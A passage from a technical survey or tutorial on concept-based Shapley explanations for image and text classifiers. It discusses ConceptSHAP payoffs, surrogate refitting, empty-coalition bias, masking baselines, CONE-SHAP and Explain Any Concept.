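for every coalition. The same then holds for every marginal contribution $\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)$, and because the Shapley value weights these contributions identically for all classes, the shares satisfy

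$$\sum_j w_j\,\phi_i(\eta_j) = \phi_i(\eta).$$

If zebras make up 30% of the examples and horses 70%, and stripes have a share of 0.8 for zebras and 0.4 for horses, the global share of stripes is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a similar decomposition for yes-or-no concepts and predictions, and notes that the score is in effect a sum over classes, each treated independently.

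Because of this identity, a concept that one class depends on can rank low globally. In a balanced set of 50 classes, a concept with a share of 0.8 for one class and zero for the others has a global share of 0.016.

It also means that a class's payoff doesn't measure how much of the classifier's accuracy on that class the concepts recover. Suppose again that the classifier is right 90% of the time on 50 classes. An easy class that the surrogate always gets right has a payoff of 0.98/0.88 = 1.11. A hard class on which the classifier's recall is only 0.6 has a payoff of 0.58/0.88 = 0.66, even if the surrogate matches the classifier perfectly. An analyst who wants to know whether the concepts suffice for a class should compare the surrogate's recall on that class directly with the classifier's.

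The constant $a_{r,j}$ does not affect the shares, because it cancels when one payoff is subtracted from another. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), which applies ConceptSHAP to the behaviour of groups of simulated agents, uses plain recall as the class payoff. Dropping the subtraction and the denominator changes the scale of the shares but not their ranking, provided that the empty coalition's payoff is its actual recall.

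### Refitting the surrogate or keeping it fixed

The surrogate can predict without the absent concepts in two ways, and the resulting shares measure different things. The analyst can train a new $g$ for every coalition, using only the scores of the concepts present, or train one $g$ on all the concepts and set the absent scores to zero.

Refitting measures how much information about the class the present concepts hold. Since a new $g$ can ignore a useless score, an extra concept cannot lower the best overall accuracy, apart from errors in training and sampling. But the new $g$ can also use information that the classifier itself never uses. Suppose a classifier separates zebras from horses with an accuracy of 0.9 on equal numbers of each. It uses only stripes, and its second part, $h$, ignores grass, although the activations still encode it. Grass appears behind 80% of the zebras and 20% of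 the horses. Given only the grass score, a refitted $g$ can learn to output zebra-like activations whenever there is grass, which $h$ then classifies as "zebra". The surrogate is right 80% of the time, so the payoff of grass alone is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75. If stripes alone already reach a payoff of 1, grass gets a share of 0.375 even though the classifier doesn't use it, and stripes get 0.625.

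A fixed $g$ that had learned to rely on stripes would give grass a share of zero here, which is closer to the truth. However, deleting the stripes score sets it to zero, which is also the score of an animal without stripes. Deleting it from a zebra with a horse-like body therefore leaves roughly the scores of a horse. The surrogate then confidently predicts "horse", and its recall for zebras falls below that of guessing. The share of stripes therefore includes credit for correcting an error that the deletion caused. Shares from a fixed surrogate describe how that surrogate behaves without certain scores, including on combinations of scores that were absent from its training data.

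An intermediate option is to train one $g$ while setting random subsets of concepts to zero, with an extra input that marks which concepts are missing. $g$ can then learn the best prediction for each coalition without a separate training run for each one. This approximates refitting and has the same main drawback, which is that concepts get credit for information that the classifier ignores.

Computing time often determines whether to refit a map for each coalition of concepts. Ten concepts require 1,024 separate maps, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* notes that training even one can take a long time. Four concepts require only 16, so refitting is easy.

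### What the definitions leave open

It is unclear which procedure produced the published ConceptSHAP values. The definition of completeness, read literally, requires finding the best $g$ for each set of concepts. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of how concepts affect language classifiers, writes the score this way for an arbitrary subset. The class formula, however, refers to a single $\hat g$ from "the optimization of completeness". A NeurIPS reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper called this notation confusing and pointed out that $g$ should depend on the set of concepts.

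Two pieces of indirect evidence favour a fixed surrogate. First, Google Research's (2024) script for the animal experiment builds one model for the Shapley calculation and passes it to the function that computes the shares. However, the script specifies 8 concepts, so it may not be the version behind the published results. Second, finding the concepts and computing the shares reportedly took about three hours on one graphics card. Refitting $g$ for even 2,000 sampled coalitions in that time would have left at most 5.4 seconds for each.

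Rescaling the scores raises a smaller problem of the same kind. If a patch has scores of 0.8 for stripes and 0.6 for grass, removing stripes leaves a grass score of 0.6, or 1.0 if the analyst rescales the remaining scores to length one. If no scores remain, the score vector has length zero and can't be rescaled. The definitions don't specify whether to rescale after removing a concept or how to handle a patch with no scores left.

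"Random prediction" is ambiguous when classes differ in size. In a dataset of 70% horses and 30% zebras, a coin toss is right 50% of the time, guessing in proportion to the class sizes 58%, and always answering "horse" 70%. If the classifier's accuracy is 0.9 and the surrogate's is 0.8, the completeness score is 0.75, 0.69 or 0.50, depending on which of these is used as random prediction.

Taking the best $g$ on the validation set would also let a flexible map memorise the answers, so the sensible reading is to train $g$ on the training examples and measure its accuracy on the validation set. The same NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper did not carefully discuss the choice of $g$, layer or threshold. Yeh and colleagues do report that the completeness score on their images of shapes stayed above 0.93 for thresholds from 0 to 0.3. They used a threshold of 0.2 for those images and 0 for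 the animal photographs. A threshold of 0 removes only negative scores.

### When the empty coalition favours one class

The class payoff can be badly misleading at the empty coalition. With no concepts, the surrogate receives the same input for every image, so it predicts the same class for all of them. It therefore classifies every image of that class correctly and every other image incorrectly.

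The following figures are the author's own calculation, not experimental results. Classes A and B, say horses and zebras, have equally many images, and there are two concepts, a plain coat and stripes. The original accuracy is 0.9, so the denominator is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With both concepts, the surrogate's recall is 0.88 for each class, and with neither it always predicts A.

| Coalition | Recall, A | Payoff, A | Recall, B | Payoff, B |
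|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.00 | −1.25 |
| plain coat | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.00 | −1.25 |
| stripes | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| both | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

By the efficiency axiom, the shares sum to 0.95 − 1.25 = −0.30 for A and 0.95 + 1.25 = 2.20 for B. The surrogate recognises the two classes equally well, but a bar chart would make the concepts appear to harm recognition of horses and to contribute more than twice the classifier's whole accuracy above chance for zebras.

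The individual shares are no easier to interpret. For horses, the plain coat gets −0.025 and stripes −0.275, because no concept can raise a recall of 1. For zebras, the plain coat gets 0.025 and stripes 2.175. Averaging the two classes hides the problem, because the resulting global shares, 0 for the plain coat and 0.95 for stripes, look ordinary.

Refitting doesn't remove the problem, because even the best possible $g$ has to predict the same class for every input when it receives no information. With more classes, the distortion is more concentrated in one class. In a balanced 50-class problem with an accuracy of 0.9, the favoured class starts at 1.11 and each of the other 49 at −0.02, so one class will have strange shares while the rest look normal.

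Setting the payoff of the empty coalition to zero can distort the individual shares, even though the statement that shares sum to the full payoff seems to require it. In the example, the shares would sum correctly to 0.95 for both classes. But the plain coat would get 0.60 for horses and −0.60 for zebras, although adding it to the empty coalition changes none of the surrogate's predictions.

Before computing shares, the analyst can quickly detect the problem by printing each class's recall for the empty and the full coalition, along with the class that the surrogate picks when it has no concepts. A negative total, or a total far above the full payoff, suggests the problem is present. Coalitions of one or two concepts are worth checking in the same way, because the surrogate may give its default answer for them too.

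The usual remedy is to replace recall with the average probability that the surrogate assigns to the correct class. If a surrogate with no concepts assigns 51% to class A and 49% to the other class, its recall for A is 1, but its average probability for A is only 0.51. If the classifier's average probability for the correct class is 0.9, the empty coalition's payoff is then 0.025 for A and −0.025 for the other class. The remedy fails if the surrogate assigns a high probability to its default class, as a fixed $g$ may well do when it has never been trained on an input of all zeros. Training with randomly removed concepts helps, because the best prediction without any information is then the frequency of each class.

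Another remedy still uses accuracy but counts both kinds of error for a class. It averages the surrogate's recall for the class with the fraction of other images that the surrogate correctly rejects. A surrogate that always predicts A then scores 0.5 for both classes. The class shares no longer average to the global shares, but this matters little if the question concerns one class.

### Fifty animal species

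Yeh and colleagues ran their largest experiment on Animals with Attributes (AwA), a collection of photographs of 50 animal species. They trained on 26,905 images and evaluated on 2,965. The classifier was Inception-V3, pretrained on ImageNet, with a test accuracy of 0.9. They discovered 70 concepts, removed near-duplicates, and computed global and class shares for the remaining 53.

Many of the important concepts were shared by several classes. Grass mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large, round black eyes mattered for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. A more rectangular head, typical of the bobcat, also mattered for lions, leopards, tigers, antelopes and gorillas. Other concepts looked like a wolf's two-coloured face, furry texture, sky or ocean, sandy ground, and a grey background like an asphalt road.

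Many of these concepts are backgrounds. The classifier may use the scene to identify the animal, but the grass and zebra example shows that a surrogate can also give credit to a background that merely tends to appear with a species. The shares alone therefore don't show whether the classifier uses the grass.

Small differences between class shares may also be unreliable. The evaluation set has about 59 images per species, so one more correct answer raises a class payoff by about 0.02. At a recall of 0.9, the standard error of a class payoff is roughly 0.04. The errors partly cancel when two coalitions are evaluated on the same images, but a ranking of 53 concepts for one species will still contain many near-ties.

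Across different numbers of concepts, the method had higher completeness scores than PCA, k-means and ACE, and much higher scores than a version of itself without the completeness objective. This is expected, because it was the only method in the comparison that trains for completeness. A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even random concepts can sometimes score highly.

A study tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Ten participants saw four images of a concept and chose which of three further images belonged with them. They were right 73% of the time for the concepts of Yeh and colleagues, 60% for k-means and 27% for PCA, compared with 33% for guessing. The study covered only three concepts per method, so it gives little evidence about the other fifty.

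### A separate classifier on the concept scores

Researchers can also do without $h$. In *PiCo*, She, Blake and colleagues (2026) study large networks that turn satellite images into embeddings, lists of several hundred numbers that other programs use for tasks such as mapping forests. Their seven concepts are physical quantities, including the chlorophyll, water and dry matter in leaves and the height and density of the canopy. They simulated 21,000 satellite images of forests with known values of these quantities, then fitted a linear model to predict each quantity from the embedding. The direction of each model's weights is the concept vector for that quantity.

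She and colleagues project each real image's embedding onto the seven vectors and standardise the results. They then train a second classifier to predict the true forest type from these seven numbers. Like the original, it is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar training examples. To evaluate a coalition, they keep this classifier fixed, retain the image's values for the concepts in the coalition, and replace the others with values from training images. The payoff is the probability of the class, averaged over many such replacements. Seven concepts form only 128 coalitions, so the Shapley values can be computed without sampling coalitions.

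This payoff avoids the problem with the empty coalition because, when every concept is absent, it equals the classifier's average probability for the class over the background images. For two balanced classes, that average should be close to 0.5.

The calculation gives shares for individual images. To score concepts for a class, She and colleagues average the absolute values of these shares over all test images and rescale the averages to sum to 1. The result differs from a ConceptSHAP class share in three ways. A concept that raises the probability of "beech" by 0.2 in half the images and lowers it by 0.2 in the rest has an average share of zero, but an average absolute share of 0.2. The average also includes images of other species, so a concept can be important for beech because it helps to rule beech out. And because the scores for each class sum to 1, they don't measure how well the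 concepts work for that class.

The second classifier retained 92.8–93.8% of the original classifier's accuracy for three broad types of forest cover, but only 70.0–83.0% for tree species. These percentages make the concepts look better than a completeness score would, because they don't subtract the accuracy expected by chance. For example, if the original classifier identifies four equally common species with 80% accuracy, a second classifier that retains 70% of that is right 56% of the time. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both accuracies gives a completeness score of 0.56, rather than 0.70.

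The method revealed differences between networks. With the OlmoEarth network, water content was the most important concept for distinguishing oak and beech from other broadleaf trees, scoring 0.31 for oak and 0.40 for beech. With Prithvi-v2, chlorophyll was the most important for both species. Strictly, the scores describe the two classifiers fitted on the concept values. The researchers suggest that users may keep the original embeddings for prediction and use the concepts only for interpretation, but acknowledge that this makes the explanations approximate.

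### Which model the shares explain

The surrogate of Yeh and colleagues contains the second part of the original classifier, so its predictions still use the original decision rule. PiCo's second classifier shares only the embedding with the original. It could rely on leaf water where the original relies on something the seven concepts do not capture, and both could be equally accurate. Omidshafiei and colleagues train a small network to predict labels from the concept scores, with no earlier classifier to explain, so their shares show which concepts are informative about the labels.

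*Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, by Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, defines the payoff as the fraction of the variance in the activations that lies in the space spanned by the concept vectors, and doesn't use predictions at all. They object that a set of concepts can predict the output well while covering only a small part of what the network represents. Their measure needs no training, and adding a duplicate vector doesn't change it. But it fully counts variation that doesn't affect the classifier's output, and it has no term for any class. A concept that decides between zebra and horse could have a tiny share if it accounts for little of the variance.

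| Method | Payoff of a coalition | What the shares explain |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | accuracy above chance, relative to the classifier | a learned map followed by the classifier's second part |
| PiCo | probability of a class, averaged over replacements | a second classifier trained on concept values |
| Omidshafiei and colleagues | recall for a class | a small network trained on concept scores |
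| Niedermayer and colleagues | fraction of activation variance | the activations at one layer |

For the first two methods, the analyst can run the explained model and the original classifier on the same held-out images and count, for each class, how often they predict the same label. If they agree on 95% of the zebras but only 60% of the horses, the shares for horses describe a model whose predictions often differ from the original classifier's.

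## Attributing one image's prediction to its regions and concepts

A concept can be important for a class but missing from a particular photograph. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, give the example of a steering wheel, which helps a classifier recognise cars but can't explain its prediction for a photograph that doesn't show one. A class-wide score assigns the steering wheel the same importance whether or not the image shows one, so explaining a single prediction requires a payoff computed from that image alone.

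The usual players are segments of the image. To evaluate a coalition $S$, the analyst keeps the pixels of its segments, takes all other pixels from a baseline image $b$, and reads the classifier's output for class $k$:

$$v(S) = f_k(x_S), \qquad x_S = m_S \odot x + (1 - m_S) \odot b$$

Here $m_S$ is 1 on the pixels of the segments in $S$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The original classifier processes every masked image, so this payoff, unlike the completeness score, needs no validation set, true label or surrogate. By the efficiency axiom, the shares sum to the output for the original image minus the output for the baseline image.

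The output can be the class's logit or its probability, and a region's share can be positive for one and negative for the other. Suppose a zebra-or-horse classifier gives a photograph a zebra logit of 12 and a horse logit of 10, so the probability of "zebra" is 0.88. Masking the animal's body lowers the logits to 9 and 5. The zebra logit falls by 3, but the probability of "zebra" rises to 0.98 because the body was stronger evidence for "horse" than for "zebra". Logits are therefore suited to finding what supports a class, while probabilities are suited to finding what distinguishes it from the other classes.

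Segment shares can't reflect the absence of a feature from the picture. A classifier may call an animal a horse partly because it has no stripes, but masking regions of the image would not reveal this.

### What to put in place of a masked region

A convolutional network needs a complete picture, so the analyst has to fill the masked regions with something. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As they masked more squares, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the picture masked, most new predictions had little to do with the original class. Predictions changed quickly even when they masked the least relevant squares first, so the black squares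 probably caused much of the change.

Inception-V3 and VGG-16 had the same problem. Using irregular segments instead of squares didn't solve it, and neither did filling the gaps with the data set's average colour or random colours.

Shapley values are particularly vulnerable because they give every coalition size the same total weight. With 50 segments of equal area, about three quarters of the weight goes to images with more than a quarter of their area masked, so a segment's share depends heavily on the classifier's output on images that are mostly filler.

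Jain and colleagues measured how the baseline colour affects explanations from LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for randomly masked images. They ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight baseline colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. The rankings for two different colours agreed only slightly more than random rankings would. LIME isn't a Shapley method, but it relies on the same kind of masked image.

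Blurring leaves the image looking more like a photograph but removes less information. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) compared four ways of removing the bird from 1,000 photographs. Inception-V3 classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly.

| Replacement for the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
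| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible background. The grey patch did worse partly because it kept the bird's outline. But the baseline with the lowest figure isn't necessarily the best. Noise looks nothing like the rest of a photograph, and some of the correct answers may come from the habitat, which is legitimate evidence for the class.

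Blurring also leaves part of the prediction unexplained. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. If the blurred picture is the baseline, this remaining probability is the value of the empty coalition, and no segment receives credit for it.

Grey filler can be misleading, as one photograph of a freight car shows. The classifier gave the original photograph a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey covered much of the background but left the car visible. Shares computed with grey filler could therefore assign most of the credit to the background, although the classifier may only be reacting to an unnatural picture.

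Inpainting produces more natural images, but it has trouble with some of the coalitions that a Shapley value needs. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and had the inpainter fill in the rest, it produced feathers and beaks, because it had learned to fill gaps from their surroundings rather than to generate a scene around an object. Inpainting also makes a segment's share reflect only what the inpainter could not reconstruct from the rest of the picture. If a segment covers half a zebra, for example, the inpainter may paint the missing half back, and the segment gets little credit even if the classifier relies on it.

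Vision transformers offer a cleaner solution because they process a picture as a set of squares, so the analyst can leave some out without filling the gaps. When Jain and colleagues did this, a transformer mostly kept its original prediction, and when the prediction changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with half the squares blacked out also reduced the problem, but the shares then explain the retrained network rather than the original.

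*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead proposes correcting the classifier's outputs. In its experiments, a linear adjustment of the logits was enough to reduce the bias, although the correction may be harder for some kinds of model. For an ordinary convolutional network, the simplest check is to compute the shares with two different baselines. If the top segments change order, the explanation depends on the baseline, and the analyst should report both versions.

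### CONE-SHAP: coalitions of neighbours

Li and colleagues developed CONE-SHAP (Concept-based Neighbor Shapley) to score concepts in a single image and in a whole class. Like ACE, it cuts each photograph into 15, 50 and 80 segments and clusters the segments by their activations. It segments with SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. It forms 20 clusters per class because Li and colleagues expected an object to have at most 20 meaningful concepts.

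The players are the segments, and the clusters serve to connect them. The payoff of a set of segments is the drop in the class logit $g_k$ when the analyst masks that set:

$$v(S) = g_k(x) - g_k(x \setminus S)$$

If the analyst includes every coalition, this payoff gives the same shares as keeping $S$ and masking everything else. The shares differ when the analyst limits the coalitions, as CONE-SHAP does.

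For each segment, CONE-SHAP considers only its neighbours, which are the segments that touch it and those in the same cluster. A patch of zebra stripes on the neck is thus a neighbour of a patch on the flank even if the two don't touch. The method draws a random group $\mathcal{N}$ of $k$ segments, counting the one to be scored, and computes an exact Shapley value within the group:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\substack{S \subseteq \mathcal{N} \\ i \in S}} \frac{1}{\binom{k-1}{|S|-1}}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

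It repeats this $M$ times and averages the results. Li and colleagues used $k = 5$ and $M = 1$. Each segment then requires 32 masked images, so a photograph with 145 segments requires at most 4,640. Computing exact values would be infeasible even for just the 50 medium-sized segments.

Masking at most five segments at a time also keeps the images closer to real photographs, though less so when an image has few segments. Five segments cover a tenth of the picture if it is divided into 50 equal segments, but a third if it is divided into 15.

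CONE-SHAP can miss evidence that appears in several places. Suppose an image shows stripes in one patch on a zebra's neck and another on its flank. Either patch alone gives a zebra logit of 4, and the logit falls to 0 only when both are masked. The exact Shapley value of each patch is 2. If the patches were not neighbours, the method would never mask both together, so each would get 0. Placing them in the same cluster makes it possible to get the correct value, which is a good reason to include patches of the same concept as neighbours.

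But the random draw can still separate the neck patch from the flank patch. If the neck patch has 12 neighbours and the method draws four of them, the flank patch is included only a third of the time. With one draw, the neck's share is 2 if the flank patch is included and 0 if it isn't. Averaging over more draws brings the share towards 2/3, not 2.

This contradicts Li and colleagues' theorem that the sampled value approaches the value for the full neighbourhood as $M$ grows. With $k$ fixed at 5, the method never masks more than four other segments, however many draws it makes. An analyst who suspects redundant evidence should therefore increase $k$, even though each increase of one doubles the number of masked images.

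### The error bound and its condition

Li and colleagues also bound the expected error from ignoring segments outside the neighbourhood. They state that it is at most $2\varepsilon$ if the mutual information between a segment and any of its neighbours is at most $\varepsilon$. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

The condition seems to concern the wrong segments. Leaving out distant segments is safe if the distant ones are irrelevant, and a weak connection to the neighbours doesn't guarantee that. The corresponding theorem of Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, an earlier method that also limits coalitions to neighbours, concerns features outside the neighbourhood. It requires

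$$I_a(X_i; X_V \mid X_U) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad I_a(X_i; X_V \mid X_U, Y) \le \varepsilon$$

for every set $U$ of neighbours and every set $V$ of features outside. Here $Y$ is the predicted label, and $I_a$ is a stricter version of mutual information, which averages the absolute value of the log ratio. In words, a region must tell almost nothing about the distant regions once some of its neighbours are known, whether or not the label is known too. The expected error is then at most $4\varepsilon$.

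Photographs rarely meet this condition. It has to hold even when $U$ is empty, so a patch of sky on the left of a picture would have to carry almost no information about the sky on the right.

The payoffs also differ, since Chen, Song and colleagues use the expected log probability of the label given the visible features, which is closely tied to mutual information, while CONE-SHAP uses logits. Doubling the weights of the classifier's last layer doubles every logit, and therefore every error, but leaves the mutual information between segments unchanged, so a bound that depends only on the segments can't hold at every logit scale. The $2\varepsilon$ result explains why neighbours might be enough, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of the error. Recomputing a few shares with larger neighbourhoods is more informative.

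### From segments to a class score

CONE-SHAP scores a concept in one photograph by adding up the shares of the segments in that concept's cluster. In one picture of a jeep, the front window scored highest, at 0.49. In another picture, which did not show the window, the body scored highest. The wheels were important in all three pictures that Li and colleagues discuss, but to different degrees.

For the class as a whole, the method averages over all segments in the cluster:

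$$SC_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|} \sum_{s \in C_j} \hat\phi(s)$$

where $C_j$ contains the segments of concept $j$ from every photograph. Photographs without the concept contribute nothing to this average, so a rare concept can rank first. Suppose steering wheels appear in 5 of 50 car photographs with a share of 2, and each photograph also has one wheel segment with a share of 1.5. The steering wheel gets the higher class score, although it adds only 0.2 per photograph on average. Reporting how many photographs contain each concept would prevent this misreading.

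The additivity axiom doesn't justify the class score either. It allows averaging over games with the same players, but the players here are segments, and each photograph has its own.

Li and colleagues tested the ranking with Inception-V3 on 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They removed the most important concepts from the images and measured the remaining accuracy, then added the same concepts one by one and measured the restored accuracy. A good ranking should give low accuracy after removal and high accuracy after addition. Occlusion scores each segment by masking it alone, and Monte Carlo SHAP estimates Shapley values from random coalitions that aren't limited to neighbours.

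| Method | Accuracy, 1 removed | 5 removed | Accuracy, 1 added | 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 60.97% | 17.88% | 11.63% | 48.57% |
| Occlusion | 34.58% | 8.38% | 44.40% | 61.36% |
| Monte Carlo SHAP | 34.48% | 5.91% | 44.56% | 63.36% |
| CONE-SHAP | 34.15% | 4.73% | 46.56% | 67.78% |
| CONE-SHAP without adjacent neighbours | 36.56% | 4.92% | 44.02% | 66.00% |
| CONE-SHAP without same-concept neighbours | 34.75% | 4.86% | 45.56% | 66.41% |

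All the masking methods did far better than ACE, which ranks concepts by TCAV score. Occlusion, the simplest of them, achieved most of the improvement. But the test also masks segments, which favours methods that compute their scores by masking.

CONE-SHAP beat Monte Carlo SHAP by only 0.33 percentage points when the most important concept was removed and by 2 points when it was added. Li and colleagues give no error bars. Even with 1,000 test images, an accuracy of about 34% would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The two methods would partly share that error if they were tested on the same images, but a gap of 0.33 points is still too small to rank them. The advantage of 4.42 points after adding five concepts is better evidence for CONE-SHAP.

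The tests of $k$ and $M$, on five random classes, also suggest how much the results vary. Both include the setting $k = 5$ and $M = 1$, where accuracy after removing the top concepts was 32.4% in the test of $k$ and 33.2% in the test of $M$. Li and colleagues concluded that five neighbours were enough, but more might have helped, because the largest improvement of any step came between $k = 4$ and $k = 5$, when this accuracy fell from 36.4% to 32.4%.

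Li and colleagues also proposed three measures of the scores themselves. Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores of the top five concepts and the average drop in the output per masked segment. CONE-SHAP reached 0.954, Monte Carlo SHAP 0.933 and ACE 0.452. Coherency is the correlation between the scores and how closely a concept's segments resemble their source pictures in the classifier's activations. CONE-SHAP reached 0.93 and Monte Carlo SHAP 0.76. Complexity is the entropy of the scores, which is lowest when one concept has nearly all the credit. Li and colleagues count low complexity as good, but if a classifier uses five concepts equally, a correct method should get a high value.

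### Explain Any Concept

SLIC groups pixels by colour and position, so its segments often cut across objects. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) instead uses segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM) as players, as HU-MCD does for its segments. The payoff for a set of segments is the classifier's prediction for the original class when all other segments are masked. The user is shown only the segments with the highest Shapley values.

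Each payoff still requires running the classifier, and Sun and colleagues set the number of random samples at 50,000. They reduce the cost with Per-Input Equivalence (PIE), a small surrogate that only has to imitate the classifier on masked versions of one photograph. Its input is a list $b$ of zeros and ones marking which segments are visible, and its output is

$$f'(b) = f_{\mathrm{fc}}(h(b))$$

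where $f_{\mathrm{fc}}$ is the classifier's own final layer, which stays fixed. The map $h$ turns the list into the activations that this layer expects. To train $h$, the analyst runs the original classifier on a sample of masked images and adjusts $h$ until the surrogate gives similar class probabilities. The surrogate then supplies the payoffs for the Shapley calculation.

A PIE surrogate keeps the classifier's final layer, much as ConceptSHAP keeps the second part of the classifier. But each surrogate applies only to the image it was trained on, so the analyst has to train a new one for every image.

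The simplicity of $h$ may limit which interactions the shares can capture. Sun and colleagues describe the scheme as a simple linear neural network. If $h$ is linear, each logit is a weighted sum of the visible segments plus a constant. Segments can then interact only when the logits are converted to probabilities, even if they strongly reinforce each other in the original classifier.

Sun and colleagues compared PIE with three alternatives, using the same sampling method. The insertion score is the average probability of the class as segments appear one by one, starting with the most important, so higher is better. The deletion score is the average probability as segments disappear in the same order, so lower is better. The results for ImageNet were as follows.

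| Source of the payoffs | Insertion | Deletion | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 81.78 | 12.47 | about 245 s |
| PIE without the classifier's final layer | 50.40 | 32.87 | about 288 s |
| Linear surrogate | 78.11 | 14.08 | 31–36 s |
| Original classifier | not reported | not reported | over 24 hours |

The classifier's final layer made a large difference. PIE scored 3.7 points better than the linear surrogate on insertion and 1.6 points better on deletion, but took about seven times as long. On COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, the insertion gain was larger (87.08 against 74.86). The 24-hour figure depends on the number of samples, so using the original classifier with fewer samples may still be feasible. Doing so for a few images would also show how far the surrogate's shares deviate from the original classifier's.

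The main comparison used a ResNet-50 classifier, with SLIC segments for the other methods. On ImageNet, Explain Any Concept had an insertion score of 83.4, ahead of 76.6 for LIME and 75.2 for DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the network. The deletion scores were much closer, at 23.8 for Explain Any Concept and 25.3 for both DeepLIFT and LIME. On COCO, Explain Any Concept led by 4.4 points on insertion and 0.4 on deletion.

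The methods used different segments, so these results don't separate the quality of the shares from the quality of the segments. If one SAM segment covers a whole train, inserting it first reveals all of the train, whereas a SLIC segment may reveal only a door. A fairer test would give every method the same segments.

The standard deviations, below 0.05 for Explain Any Concept, measure variation only across repeated runs, not across different images. The method's deletion score on ImageNet was 23.8 in the main comparison but 12.5 in the comparison of surrogates. This difference is far larger than any gap between the method and its closest competitors.

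The user study had six participants, all graduate students in relevant fields. For each of 200 photographs, three of them each picked the most understandable of eight explanations, shown in random order. At least two agreed on 184 photographs, choosing Explain Any Concept for 137 and DeepLIFT, the runner-up, for 13. The participants preferred whole objects to scattered fragments. But a clean outline of a train can be easy to understand even if the classifier relies on the rails, and nobody tested whether the explanations helped participants predict what the classifier would do.

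### When a segment counts as a concept

Like saliency maps, segment shares show where the important evidence is but not what it is, even though segments have sharper edges. The segments in Explain Any Concept are concepts in the sense that people can name them. However, the method doesn't connect a dog's head in one photograph with a dog's head in another, so the segments aren't patterns that recur across images.

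CONE-SHAP makes that connection by clustering the classifier's own activations. Putting SAM outlines through the same step, as HU-MCD does, would combine good outlines with concepts that span a whole class. Sun and colleagues warn that SAM may work less well on some kinds of image, and a pattern such as fur texture or dim lighting may have no outline.

A classifier may use segments with similar activations in different ways, so the spread of shares within a cluster also matters. If window segments in jeep photographs have shares between 0.4 and 0.6, "window" is a reasonable unit for explaining the class. If the shares range from −1 to 2, an average of 0.5 hides that windows help the prediction in some photographs and hurt it in others. The cluster may contain two different patterns, or a window's effect may depend on what else is in the picture. In either case, the share from the individual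 photograph is more informative than the class score, and "this region" is a more accurate label than "window".

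## Applying the method to text classifiers

Removing a word from a text can reverse the meaning of the words around it, whereas masking part of a photograph leaves the rest unchanged. An analyst explaining a text classifier therefore has to decide more carefully how to divide the text into parts and what it means for a part to be absent.

### Removing words from a text

The closest counterpart to masking image segments is to treat each word as a player. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) follows a common practice and replaces removed tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads, with a padding token. Padding normally just brings short texts up to the length of longer ones, so a padding token in the middle of a sentence is an unfamiliar input, much like a black square in a photograph. The baseline is a text made only of padding, and the classifier's output for it is not guaranteed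 to be neutral.

Negation causes problems even if the classifier handles missing words well. Suppose a film-review classifier gives "not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive, "good" 0.9, "not" 0.4 and an empty text 0.5. Adding "good" raises the probability by 0.4 when the text is empty and lowers it by 0.3 when "not" is present, so its share is the average, 0.05. The share of "not" is −0.45. The arithmetic is right, but a reader would wrongly take the positive share for "good" as a sign that the phrase contains slight praise. If the analyst treats "not good" as a single player, its share is −0.40.

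Whole sentences make safer players because deleting one usually leaves the grammar intact. They also keep the number of coalitions small, with only 1,024 for a review of ten sentences. Deleting a sentence can still change the meaning, however. For example, removing the second sentence from "I expected to hate this film. I was wrong." turns a favourable remark into a hostile one.

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) treats only the content words of a large language model's prompt as players, ignoring articles, prepositions and conjunctions. The payoff is the similarity between the model's response and a target text, so the method explains responses rather than class predictions. A word's score is the average payoff of sampled coalitions that include it minus the average payoff of those that don't. If every coalition is equally likely to be sampled, this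 estimates the raw Banzhaf value rather than the Shapley value.

ConceptSHAP avoids broken sentences because it leaves the text alone and removes concept scores instead, which moves the difficulty to the surrogate.

### Windows of words and how to read a concept

Yeh and colleagues use overlapping ten-word windows for reviews, so a 200-word review has 191 windows and, with four concepts, 764 concept scores. Some windows will cut a phrase in the wrong place. "Not by any stretch of the imagination an excellent film" fits one window, but the next window starts after "not" and contains only the praise. The surrogate receives the scores of all the windows, so it may be able to correct for this, but the passages an analyst reads can be misleading.

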